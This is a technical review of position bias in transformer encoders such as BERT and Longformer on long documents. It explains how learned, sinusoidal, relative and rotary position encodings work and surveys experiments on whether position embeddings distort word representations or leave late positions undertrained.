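# Position bias in transformer encoders on long documents: do learned position embeddings make a model depend on where words occur?

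## How encoders represent word order, and when dependence on position is spurious

A transformer encoder is a neural network that reads a whole text at once and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify the text, label its words or find it in a search. The best known is BERT, which Google published in 2018. The core of the network ignores word order, so BERT adds a position vector to each word's vector, with a different one for each of up to 512 positions. BERT learns these position vectors in training. They let it distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but they may also lead it to treat the same words differently at the start and end of a long document, even when the task gives no reason to.

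In *Technical Report*, Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023) trained BERT to find names in Reuters news text and tested it on a sentence containing the surname Bitar. When that sentence was the whole input, BERT correctly labelled Bitar as a person. When they put another sentence in front, moving Bitar to the middle of the input, BERT labelled it as an organisation. BERT could have learned to associate early positions with persons, because more than half of all person names in the training data are among the first five words of their text. But the added sentence also made the input longer and gave BERT other words to draw on, so the example alone does not show which change flipped the label.

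### From a text to a vector

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It adds a [CLS] token at the front and, when it reads two texts together, separates them with a [SEP] token. Each token starts as a stored vector, and a stack of layers (12 in the smaller version of BERT) then updates each vector using the others.

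The revising happens through attention. For the token at position i, a layer computes a score against every token j in the input:

αᵢⱼ = (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / √d

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the current vectors of the two tokens, d is the dimension of those vectors, and Q and K are learned matrices. Softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to one. The layer multiplies every token's vector by a third learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and uses the result to update token i. In an encoder, every token can attend to every other, while the causal mask in a decoder such as GPT-2 restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it.

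After the last layer, the encoder still has one vector per token, which suits tasks like finding names. Classifying a document or embedding it for search requires a single vector. Pooling produces this vector, either by averaging the token vectors or by taking the [CLS] token's vector.

BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it is trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Of the tokens, 15% are selected at random and most of those are hidden, and the model learns to predict the selected tokens from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, a developer adds an output layer and trains the whole model further on labelled examples of one task. Both stages update the position vectors, so either can introduce a dependence on position.

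### Ways to encode position

BERT's scheme is the learned absolute position embedding. The input at position i is

xᵢ = wᵢ + pᵢ

where wᵢ is the vector of the word and pᵢ the trainable vector of the index. (BERT adds a third vector as well, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two texts.) In the first layer the attention score therefore becomes

αᵢⱼ = ((wᵢ + pᵢ)Q) · ((wⱼ + pⱼ)K) / √d

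and depends on places as well as words. The position vectors form a table with 512 rows. There is no row 513, and nothing in the design makes row 400 resemble row 399. Whatever resemblance there is has to come from training, and Wang, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *On Position Embeddings in BERT*, found that neighbouring rows do generally end up closer to each other than distant ones.

The original 2017 transformer also had a version that used fixed sinusoidal position vectors instead of trainable ones. Each vector pᵢ contains sin(ωₖi) and cos(ωₖi) for frequencies ωₖ = 10000^(−2k/d). The high frequencies distinguish neighbouring positions, while the low ones vary over thousands of positions. The dot product of pᵢ and pⱼ is a sum of terms cos(ωₖ(i − j)), so before Q and K transform the vectors, it depends only on the distance between the two positions.

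Distance is often what matters in language. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, compare "The cat chased the dog" with "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". The extra word raises the index of everything after it, while the distance from cat to dog stays the same and the meaning hardly changes. Relative encodings build this in. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, set out two of them. One, by Shaw and colleagues, adds a learned vector for the distance j − i to the key:

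αᵢⱼ = (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK + aⱼ₋ᵢ) / √d

The other, from Google's T5 model, adds a learned number bⱼ₋ᵢ to the score. Both treat all distances beyond a cut-off, such as 128, as equal.

Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the vectors xᵢQ and xⱼK instead of adding anything to the input. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair, as a point in a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the notation of *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026), pair t at position p rotates by p·ωₜ. When the model takes the dot product of two rotated vectors, the rotations affect the result only through the difference between their angles, which is proportional to the distance between the tokens. The simpler ALiBi method lowers the attention score between two tokens by a penalty "proportional to their distance", in its inventors' words as quoted in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in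 Language Models* (2025).

An encoder can still depend on where in a document a word occurs. [CLS] is at the front, so it is close to words in the opening line and far from those on the last page. Ke and colleagues worry that attention heads that concentrate on nearby tokens would tie [CLS] to the first few words, although its vector is supposed to represent the whole text.

BERT and its successor RoBERTa use learned absolute position vectors. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, list Longformer, which takes inputs of about 4,000 tokens, in the same group. Most newer encoders use rotary encoding. *Avey-B* (2026) names NomicBERT and ModernBERT as examples, and Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, write that they chose it for ModernBERT partly because it makes the context easy to extend, in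 their case to 8,192 tokens. The older design is still in use, though. Warner and colleagues note that working pipelines quite often still run on the original BERT, and in July 2026 the download counter on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, showed 95.3 million for the standard English version.

### Why position bias needs a position signal

Suppose an encoder has no position encoding of any kind, and someone shuffles its input. The score αᵢⱼ depends only on the vectors of the two tokens, so each pair of tokens keeps the score it had. Each token's weighted sum then runs over the same vectors with the same weights, in a different order, and comes out the same. The remaining operations in a layer work on one token at a time. What leaves the first layer is therefore the old set of vectors in the new order, and the same reasoning carries through every later layer. Dufter and colleagues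 write this in one line. If X is the matrix of token vectors, T the transformer and P a matrix that reorders rows, then

T(PX) = P·T(X)

The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes this using two terms that many papers confuse. The output for a given token is invariant to reordering, while the output as a whole is equivariant, meaning it is reordered along with the input.

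Without position information, a transformer encoder gives "cat" the same final vector in "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat". The average of the token vectors and the [CLS] vector are also the same, so no classifier that uses these vectors can tell who is chasing whom. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) states as a theorem that such a model cannot solve any task whose answer depends on word order. The same argument implies that the model cannot have a position bias, because moving a sentence from the top of a document to the bottom only reorders the tokens.

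The proof covers a bare encoder that receives the whole text. Real systems have side channels through which location can still affect the output:

- Truncation cuts off whatever exceeds the maximum length. If the deciding sentence is on page five of a report, it never reaches BERT at all, and from outside this looks like an extreme preference for openings.
- Padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length, gives away how long a text is unless the model masks it. ModernBERT removes padding altogether.
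- Special tokens act as landmarks. Under a relative encoding, the distance to [CLS] gives back a word's absolute position, and the boundary at [SEP] separates a first part from a second.
- Some encoders restrict attention to a window. In ModernBERT two layers out of three let a token attend only within a 128-token window, and which tokens fall inside it depends on their order, so the reordering argument fails for those layers even without rotary encoding.

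Decoders differ from encoders because their causal mask carries information about order. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that this is why researchers have been able to train decoders with no position encoding.

### The channel and the cause

An encoder needs some position signal before it can have a position bias, but this doesn't mean that the signal causes the bias. A position vector makes it possible for a model to treat positions 3 and 300 differently, but it doesn't determine which of them the model will favour.

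Yu and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two. They fine-tuned BERT as a dense retriever, a model that embeds queries and documents separately and ranks documents by how similar the vectors are. They trained one version on about 41,000 pairs in which the first third of the document answered the query, another on pairs with the answer in the last third, and another on an even mixture of beginnings, middles and ends. They tested each version on passages sorted into six bins by the answer's position, and fitted a line through the six nDCG@10 scores. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the closer the right passage is to the top of the first ten results. They then repeated the procedure with BERT's position vectors set to zero and frozen.

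| Place of the evidence in fine-tuning | Slope per bin, position vectors intact | Slope per bin, position vectors zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | −0.0297 | +0.0010 |
| End | +0.0476 | −0.0001 |
| Evenly spread | +0.0060 | +0.0014 |

With the position vectors intact, the fitted line for the version trained on beginnings falls by about 0.15 from the first bin to the last, and the line for the version trained on ends rises by about 0.24. Both versions started from the same pre-trained BERT with the same position vectors and differed only in where the evidence appeared during training, so this difference reversed the sign of the slope. Zeroing the vectors flattened both lines, which shows that the dependence on position came through them. Losing word order lowered average retrieval scores only slightly, from between 0.41 and 0.49 to between 0.39 and 0.47.

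The zeroing result holds for one encoder on short passages, and Yu and colleagues claim no more than that. A slight hump in the middle bins remained in all three versions, which they attribute to truncation or quirks of the data. The link between training placement and the direction of the bias is much broader. They found it in all eight models they fine-tuned, which included learned, rotary and ALiBi encodings and one decoder with no explicit encoding. Simply replacing BERT's position vectors with rotary encoding may therefore not remove the bias, because the same lopsided training data can still create it through the new encoding.

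### When dependence on position is spurious

Position bias is a systematic change in a model's output or accuracy when the same content moves to another place in the input. It does not include ordinary sensitivity to word order. An encoder should distinguish "the cat chases the dog" from "the dog chases the cat", because the two sentences mean different things. But if "the cat chases the dog" moves intact from line 2 to line 200, its meaning stays the same, and a model that now gets it wrong has a position bias.

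Position can be a useful cue in news articles, where writers put the main facts first, so a model that identifies an article's topic benefits from giving the opening extra weight. A positional shortcut is a position bias that a model learned because position predicted the answer in training, although position does not define the task. For example, the number of words before the name "Bitar" does not determine whether Bitar is a person. The same regularity can be a sensible prior in one setting and a shortcut in another. A retriever that learned from news to favour openings can miss the clause on page 40 that decides a contract dispute, and a test set whose evidence also comes early won't reveal the problem.

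A model can lose accuracy on long inputs without having position bias. A longer text contains more irrelevant words, and pooling has to fit more content into a vector of the same size. If accuracy drops by the same amount wherever the evidence sits, the drop is not position bias. Distinguishing the two requires moving the evidence while keeping the length fixed, which ordinary datasets seldom allow. In CoNLL03, the collection that Bitar comes from, 80% of the texts have 25 words or fewer and only 3.5% have 50 or more, so any word at position 60 is also in an unusually long input.

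When researchers can control where the evidence appears, they often summarise a model's sensitivity to position with the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI), which is one minus the ratio of its worst score to its best across evidence positions. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of ModernBERT on early evidence, it scored 0.778 on documents with the evidence at the beginning and 0.447 on documents with the evidence at the end, a PSI of about 0.43. A PSI of 0 means no sensitivity to position, but a model that does equally badly at every position also gets 0, so the PSI has to be reported with the average score.

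There are four main explanations for why encoders favour some positions over others, and more than one may be true of the same model. The first is that adding position vectors to word vectors distorts what the model learns about the words. The second is that the vectors for late positions are poorly trained, because most training texts are short and these vectors receive few updates. The third is that the model learns the bias from its training data, where the answer or the evidence tends to appear in the same part of the text. The fourth is that attention and pooling produce the bias by giving the opening words more influence on the final vector. This would fit a finding that *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) reports from earlier work, that changing the start of a text shifts an encoder's embedding more than making the same change in the middle or at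 the end.

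## The case that position embeddings distort what a model learns about words

BERT adds the position vector to the word vector before the first layer, so the network never receives the word by itself. According to the distortion view, what BERT learns about a word at one position is therefore partly about that position, and the same word elsewhere will activate the learned feature more weakly or not at all.

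Position encodings applied inside attention avoid this. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) notes that when position enters only through the attention scores, the other parts of a layer process a text the same way wherever it occurs. These parts are the learned matrices, the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and layer normalization, which rescales each vector. In BERT, they all receive position information along with the word.

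### A word that crosses the threshold at one position only

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose a surname has the vector w = (1, 0), position 3 has p₃ = (0, 0.5) and position 300 has p₃₀₀ = (0, −0.5). In the training texts the surname occurs only at position 3, so a linear classifier that detects person names always receives it as w + p₃ = (1, 0.5). Gradient descent moves the classifier's weights towards the inputs it should accept, so suppose they also end up at (1, 0.5). The classifier labels a token as a person if its score exceeds 0.9.

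- Score at position 3: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25
- Score at position 300: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75

The model classifies the surname as a person at position 3 but not at position 300. If the training texts had placed it equally often at both positions, the average input would have been (1, 0), the weights would have pointed in that direction, and the score would have been 1 at both positions. Adding position embeddings to word embeddings therefore makes distortion possible, but whether it happens depends on the training data.

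Moving a sentence within a document can change the averaged document vector only through a non-linear step, such as a threshold in the feed-forward network or the softmax in attention. If an encoder only averaged its input vectors, the result would be the average word vector plus the average position vector. Moving a sentence would change neither average, because the document would still contain the same words and fill the same positions.

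### Four terms in one attention score

In the first layer, attention compares the sum wᵢ + pᵢ with the sum wⱼ + pⱼ. Multiplying out the score gives four terms:

αᵢⱼ = [ (wᵢQ)·(wⱼK) + (wᵢQ)·(pⱼK) + (pᵢQ)·(wⱼK) + (pᵢQ)·(pⱼK) ] / √d

The word-word term compares the two words, and the position-position term compares their positions. Of the two cross terms, the word-position term can make a word attend more to certain positions, and the position-word term can make whatever word is at a given position attend more to certain words.

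Suppose a contract contains the word "liability" at positions 20 and 400, and some token i attends to both. The word-word term is the same for both copies, and so is the position-word term, since it depends only on pᵢ and the word. Any difference in their attention scores must come from the two terms that contain pⱼ. If these add up to 2 for the early copy and 0 for the late one, softmax gives the early copy about 7.4 times (e²/e⁰) as much weight in the updated vector of token i.

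Ke and colleagues, who wrote out this expansion, object that it uses the same matrices Q and K for both words and positions, which are very different kinds of information. They also object to the cross terms, which represent a link between a word and its place in the input. They see little reason to expect such a link, because BERT's training inputs join pieces of text in a way that lets almost any word appear almost anywhere.

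Ke and colleagues then plotted the four terms for a pre-trained BERT on a batch of sentences, and the two cross terms looked uniform. This weakens the distortion view more than it supports it. If the cross terms are flat, pre-training has not tied particular words to particular positions, and any positional preference in the first layer must come from the position-position term, which is the same for every word. That term could still produce a position bias, but it wouldn't distort what BERT has learned about words. The plot covers only the first layer, before any fine-tuning, and they judged its uniformity by eye.

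### Giving words and positions separate weights

If sharing weights does harm, separating them should help. Ke and colleagues built a version of BERT called TUPE in which only the word vectors enter the network. Each attention score gets its position part from separate matrices, U and V:

αᵢⱼ = (xᵢQ)·(xⱼK) / √(2d) + (pᵢU)·(pⱼV) / √(2d)

TUPE removes the cross terms and also treats [CLS] differently, to keep it from favoring the opening words. For any pair that includes [CLS], it replaces the position part of the attention score with one of two learned numbers, one for attention from [CLS] and one for attention to it. Both numbers are the same wherever the other word occurs in the document.

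They pre-trained each version on the same 16 GB of text and fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging grammar, sentiment and paraphrase. They also trained two intermediate versions to show the effect of each change. CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, has its own column here.

| Version | GLUE average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.96 | 55.19 |
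| Separate matrices, cross terms kept | 83.64 | 59.73 |
| Separate matrices, no cross terms | 83.81 | 59.46 |
| Full TUPE, with [CLS] freed from position | 84.47 | 63.09 |

Of the total gain of 1.51 points, 0.68 comes from using separate matrices, 0.17 from removing the cross terms and 0.66 from freeing [CLS]. The small gain from removing the cross terms is consistent with the plot, where those terms are flat. The gain from separate matrices suggests that sharing them lowers the score.

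CoLA alone accounts for more than half of the average gain, and without it the average rises by only about 0.7 points. Nearly all the benefit of freeing [CLS] comes from CoLA and RTE, a small task about whether one short text implies another. A bias towards the first few words should do the most damage on long inputs, which neither task has. Ke and colleagues showed that their design makes a better model of short English texts, but they didn't test whether accuracy changed when content moved.

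A more recent attempt to separate position from meaning did not improve GLUE scores. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) splits each token's vector into 720 dimensions for meaning and 48 for position, with separate attention matrices for each part. The two parts interact only in the feed-forward network. The paper compares this encoder with three others of similar size that use learned absolute, relative and rotary encodings. The separated model averaged 0.78 on GLUE, while the learned absolute and rotary models averaged 0.79.

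The separated model had the best score on 42 of 65 phenomena in a benchmark that measures how much linguistic information a simple classifier can extract from a model's vectors. Its average on syntax was 0.75, against 0.71 for learned absolute vectors. Some of that gain may come from size, since the separated model had about 6% more parameters, and a rotary model with the same total width reached 0.73. Lequeu and colleagues also gave training texts random starting positions, so that every position vector was trained equally often and words didn't become associated with particular places. An ordinary BERT is trained without random starting positions, so separation might help it more.

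### Traces of position in trained vectors

One distortion clearly comes from position vectors, and it affects every token. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that a few dimensions of BERT's and RoBERTa's token vectors have extreme values whatever the word. In BERT, the 557th of 768 dimensions has the lowest value in 96.6% of token vectors. The same outlier appears in the position vector for the first place in the input, which [CLS] always occupies, but not in the other position vectors or in the word vectors. Layer normalization then spreads it to other tokens, because after rescaling a vector it multiplies each dimension by a learned number that is the same for all tokens, and this number is unusually large for dimension 557.

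Luo and colleagues checked the link between position vectors and the outliers by pre-training RoBERTa twice, with and without the vectors. The outliers appeared only in the version with position vectors. The comparison is imperfect because the version without them was also a far worse language model. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 354, against 4.3 for the other.

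These outliers distort comparisons between vectors. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When all vectors share a huge value in one dimension, the cosine similarity of every pair rises. When Luo and colleagues set the outliers to zero, the correlation between BERT's similarity scores and human ratings of sentence pairs rose from 58.6 to 63.1 on one standard benchmark. A trained classifier, however, can learn to ignore a dimension that is always extreme. When they trained classifiers on the vectors for three sentiment tasks, removing the outliers changed accuracy by at most half a point.

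The outlier hardly varies from token to token, and a constant offset can't by itself make a model treat position 3 differently from position 300.

The position vectors of encoders also contain information other than position. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) used linear regression to try to recover each position's index from its vector, and then tried to tell from two vectors which position comes first.

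| Position vectors | Average error in index | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed sinusoidal | 0.0 | 5.08% |

Wang and Chen attribute the difference to the training task. BERT and RoBERTa predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, and the nearest words are usually enough, so exact positions matter less than they do for GPT-2, which uses only the words before. BERT's position vectors also spread over many more dimensions than a simple count from 1 to 512 would need. Wang and Chen infer that the vectors carry more complex information than position alone, though they don't identify it. If so, BERT adds more than position information to each word.

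Position bias is still possible with an average error of 34. Always guessing the middle of the 512 positions would give an average error of 128, so BERT's vectors do distinguish the beginning of an input from its end, which is enough for a model to favor openings. Wang and Chen also saw a break in BERT's vectors at position 128, the maximum length in the first stage of its pre-training. This break is relevant to whether late positions get enough training.

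### Moving a text without changing it

The most direct test of the distortion view changes the position vectors and nothing else. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, did this with a phase shift. They kept a sentence as it was but numbered its tokens from k instead of from the beginning, so that

xᵢ = wᵢ + pᵢ₊ₖ

The shift leaves the words, their order and the distances between them unchanged, so it would make no difference if the model had learned to use only relative positions.

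Sinha and colleagues tested 11 public models with learned absolute position vectors, including the encoder RoBERTa, the decoders GPT-2 and OPT, and the encoder-decoder BART. All of the models did badly when the whole input moved. They did better when [CLS] stayed at its usual position and an end-of-sentence token came before the text, so the researchers used that arrangement throughout.

The first experiment used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. As the shift grew, scores fell steeply for every model except RoBERTa. More than 70% of the sentences had their lowest GPT-2 perplexity at a shift of 0, where texts usually begin, while many had their lowest RoBERTa perplexity at other shifts. Attention patterns also changed drastically in every layer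 of GPT-2, but much less in RoBERTa.

The second experiment tested OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on six prompted tasks. Accuracy usually fell with the shift, and it fell most when the prompt contained no worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, the losses ranged from 2% to 40%. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The decline was uneven, and some prompts worked better at a shift of 1,000 than at 0.

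The third experiment is the most relevant to encoders in practical use. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT on three GLUE tasks at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300, and tested every version at all four. Averaged over the models, performance dropped whenever the test shift differed from the training shift. They suggest that the models had overfitted to the positions used in fine-tuning. Such overfitting is the two-dimensional example on a larger scale, because the weights adapt to words combined with a particular range of position vectors.

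Performance was also worse when training and testing used the same nonzero shift. Overfitting in fine-tuning can't explain this drop, because the test positions were the same as the training positions. The drop suggests that the vectors for later positions were already less useful before fine-tuning, perhaps because they had received fewer updates in pre-training.

Two features of the set-up limit what we can conclude about encoders from the shifts. Because [CLS] stays at the front, a shift of 300 leaves 300 unused positions between it and the text, which never happens in ordinary training texts. The worst results also came from decoders, whose position vectors, at least in GPT-2, are the most exact. RoBERTa, the only pure encoder tested, was the most robust.

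In some systems, phase shifts happen by accident. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) studies text classifiers that process several texts at once and add filler tokens to make them equally long. Filler on the left pushes the text to higher positions. A 50-token text occupies positions 462 to 511 when padded to 512 tokens, but positions 10 to 59 when padded to 60.

Changing the width in this way flipped about one in five labels for GPT-2 classifiers with learned position vectors. The models masked out the filler, so the filler itself didn't cause the flips. The effect disappeared when Kasa and colleagues numbered only the real tokens during both training and use, and it returned when they restored the old numbering. A left-padded model with rotary encoding changed no labels.

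This is good evidence that learned position vectors can change a prediction even when the text stays the same. BERT's labels didn't change either, but that doesn't measure BERT's robustness, because its padding goes on the right and its tokens kept the same positions.

### How far words and positions overlap

The main reply to the distortion view is that a network can keep word and position information separate even after adding the two vectors. If all word vectors lie in one subspace and all position vectors lie in another that is orthogonal to it, a later layer can recover either vector exactly. BERT's 768 dimensions leave plenty of room for two such subspaces.

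Trained models come close to it. In GPT-2, the highest cosine similarity between any word vector and any position vector is 0.15, according to Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*. Gibson notes that layer normalization still mixes the two, because it divides the sum by its length, so the word's share becomes

w / |w + p|

and a longer position vector shrinks the word. When the two vectors are at right angles, |w + p| equals √(|w|² + |p|²), so the word's share stays the same as long as all position vectors have about the same length. In GPT-2 they roughly do, but only after the first 100 positions or so. The protection is weakest at the beginning of the input.

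Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured the overlap throughout the network, and in BERT as well as GPT-2. They took the vectors of thousands of texts at each layer and split each one into four parts:

h = μ + pos + ctx + resid

Here μ is the average of all vectors, pos is what tokens at the same position have in common across texts, ctx is what tokens in the same text have in common across positions, and resid is the remainder. In BERT, pos was large but occupied only about 12 dimensions. Its cosine similarity with ctx averaged about 0.045, below the roughly 0.1 reported for random vectors. When the parts are this close to orthogonal, the cross terms in the attention score can largely vanish in every layer, as Ke and colleagues found in the first layer.

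Song and Zhong's result shows that position doesn't interfere with a document's topic, but it doesn't settle whether position affects how BERT represents individual words. This is partly because the ctx part describes a whole text, in practice its topic, and not a single word. If BERT represented "Bitar" one way at position 3 and another way at position 300, the difference would end up in resid, which they call "not negligible" and leave for later work.

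The argument also has a gap, because a network can ignore position when position vectors are at right angles to word vectors, but it won't necessarily do so. In the two-dimensional example, the surname's vector, (1, 0), was already at right angles to the position vectors, (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The classifier still failed at position 300 because its weights pointed partly along the position axis. If anything, keeping position in separate directions makes it easier for a classifier to use position when it happens to predict the label.

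Models can also learn to keep position and meaning apart without a separate position vector. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, studied decoders with rotary encoding, which multiplies position into the attention score and could in principle combine it with meaning in complicated ways. In the trained models, the scores were nearly the sum of one part that depends on distance and another that depends on the word attended to. This sum had a correlation of 0.959 with the real scores. The feature pattern behind the separation doesn't appear in models with random weights, so training produces it.

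### Pre-training or fine-tuning

If training tends to keep words and positions separate, position must get back into the predictions at some stage. Most of the evidence suggests that this happens during fine-tuning.

Masked-word training encourages an encoder to discard position information by its last layer. Lequeu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover each token's position from its vector at every layer of their model with learned absolute position vectors. The probes explained 99% of the variation in position after the first layer and 82% after the fifth, but less than 35% after the sixth and last. The last layer is used to predict words, and storing position there leaves less capacity for that. To test this explanation, they retrained the separated model to use the position dimensions for word prediction as well, and those dimensions then lost position information in the last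 layer too.

*Dwell in the Beginning* (2024) reports a similar difference between training stages for T5 and a model with rotary encoding. After pre-training alone, these models filled in missing words about equally well in all ten parts of a document. A preference for the beginning appeared as soon as training to produce document embeddings began. Neither model uses learned absolute vectors, so the finding shows only that ordinary language modelling need not create the bias.

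Yu and colleagues included BERT and Longformer in their tests. Before any retrieval training, they compared each document's embedding with those of its ten segments and found that the encoders only mildly favoured the opening. The strong preferences appeared after fine-tuning. In their experiment with early and late evidence, fine-tuning gave the same pre-trained BERT opposite biases.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the influence of position. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) compared two encoders before and after contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes other texts apart. One of them, MiniLM, uses absolute position vectors. Both became much less sensitive to position, even when the words were in random order. This isn't quite the same as having less position bias in long documents, since a model can ignore word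 order within a sentence and still favour the top of a document. But the result shows that fine-tuning on top of summed vectors doesn't always increase the influence of position.

These results are consistent if adding position embeddings to word vectors makes position available to the model and fine-tuning determines how much the model uses it. This is a weaker claim than the distortion view. On this account, the addition itself also explains less of the position bias, because Ben Amor and colleagues found that versions of BERT with relative and rotary encodings also lost accuracy on names later in the input, even though rotary encoding adds nothing to the word vectors.

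The role of pre-training is harder to dismiss for late positions. The losses at matched shifts of 100 and more, and the break Wang and Chen saw at position 128, suggest that BERT-style models start fine-tuning with position vectors of unequal quality.

### Long documents remain untested

None of these experiments tests the mechanism on a long document. Ke and colleagues used GLUE, where most inputs are a sentence or two. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned on inputs of at most 128 tokens, and Lequeu and colleagues stopped at 512, which they list as a limitation. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Longformer, which has about 4,000 positions. But of their benchmarks that group scores by where the evidence occurs, they ran it only on the one with shorter passages. They also tested it on three standard retrieval collections, which don't control where the evidence occurs.

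The phase shift doesn't extend easily to long inputs, either. BERT has 512 position vectors, so a text of n tokens can move by at most 512 − n places. A 100-token text can move by up to 412 places, but a 500-token text can move by only 12. Longformer has more positions, so a 1,000-token report could start anywhere in roughly the first 3,000.

Even that would show only how the model handles a report as it moves through the table of position vectors, not the effect of adding those vectors to word vectors. Isolating that effect would require training two long-input encoders on the same data, one that adds the two kinds of vector and one that keeps them separate, as TUPE does. Researchers would then fine-tune both with the evidence spread evenly over each document and compare their accuracy by where the evidence occurs. If only the model that adds the vectors still did worse on late evidence,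 the addition would be the cause.

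## The case that late positions are poorly trained

Training updates a position vector only when a text is long enough to reach that position, so the vectors for the last of BERT's 512 positions get the fewest updates. If BERT handles words less well at positions with poorly trained vectors, its accuracy should fall towards the end of a long document, whatever words appear there.

### Why padding leaves late vectors unchanged

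In BERT, padding fills the end of the input. A padding token gets a position vector like any other token. But a mask sets every real token's attention to padding to zero, and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, depends only on real tokens. If position j holds padding, changing its vector pⱼ leaves the loss L exactly as it was:

∂L/∂pⱼ = 0

Gradient descent moves each parameter according to its gradient, so pⱼ stays where it is. (Weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, may still pull it towards zero.)

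Counting positions from 0, a training text updates the embedding for position j only if it has more than j tokens. Suppose half the training texts have 128 tokens, 30% have 256 and 20% have 512. Then every text updates the embedding for position 50, half of them update the one for position 200, and only 20% update the one for position 400.

Each training step combines the gradients of a whole batch, so one long text in the batch is enough to update the vectors for late positions. If 20% of texts have 512 tokens, the chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The vector for position 400 therefore changes in nearly every step, although each change draws on fewer texts than a change to an early position's vector.

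### Undertrained and unsupervised positions

A position is undertrained if its vector received few or no updates in a given stage of training. It is unsupervised if no training example had the label, answer or evidence there, even if training updated its vector.

Suppose every training document fills all 512 positions but has its answer in the first 100 tokens. The words at position 400 still affect the output through attention, so every document updates that vector. Position 400 is not undertrained, but the model has never had to find an answer there. The two conditions lead to different predictions:

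| | Undertrained late positions | Unsupervised late positions |
|---|---|---|
| What the bias follows | Length of the training texts | Place of the answers in them |
| Direction, with padding at the end | Always against late content | Against whichever part lacked answers |
| Effect of training on full-length texts | Removes the bias | Leaves it, unless answers also move |
| Encodings with no stored vector per position | Not affected | Affected |

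When training texts are short, the vectors for late positions get little training, and late positions never hold an answer. Training on three versions of the same dataset could show which of these causes the bias. The first version would use 128-token texts followed by padding. The second would replace the padding with unrelated text, so that late vectors get updates but late positions still never hold an answer. The third would put the unrelated text in front as often as behind, so that answers occur throughout the input. The second version should remove most of the bias if the cause is too little training, but only the third will if the cause is the lack of answers at late positions.

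### Short inputs in pre-training

Google pre-trained BERT for a million steps, using inputs of 128 tokens for the first 90% to save computation and inputs of 512 tokens for the last 10%. Training therefore updated the position vectors from position 128 onwards in at most a tenth of the steps.

Those updates were also small, because the learning rate, which sets their size, fell linearly after a short warm-up. If it fell to zero over the full million steps, the last tenth of the steps contributed only about 1% of the sum of all learning rates. The late vectors could therefore move much less than the early ones, which would fit the break that Wang and Chen saw at position 128.

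Even so, at 256 inputs per step, a tenth of BERT's pre-training is 25.6 million inputs, far more than most fine-tuning sets contain. Late vectors are trained less than early ones, but they may still be trained well enough to work.

RoBERTa and ELECTRA are later encoders with the same kind of position vectors as BERT. Both used 512-token inputs throughout pre-training, as Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) note in *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*. If short inputs in pre-training cause the problem, these two models should suffer less from it than BERT.

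Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020), in *Longformer*, extended RoBERTa from 512 positions to 4,096 by copying its 512 position vectors eight times. They chose copying because attention in BERT-style models concentrates on nearby tokens, and copying preserves the relations between neighbouring positions except where one copy meets the next.

"Longformer: The Long-Document Transformer" reports how well the model predicted hidden words, in bits per character, where lower is better. RoBERTa scored 1.846 on ordinary 512-token inputs. Before any further training, Longformer scored 10.299 with random vectors for the new positions and 1.957 with copied ones. Training only the new position vectors, with everything else frozen, then improved the score to 1.850. Untrained vectors nearly stop the model from working, but a late position doesn't need many updates of its own if its vector resembles one the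 network was already trained with.

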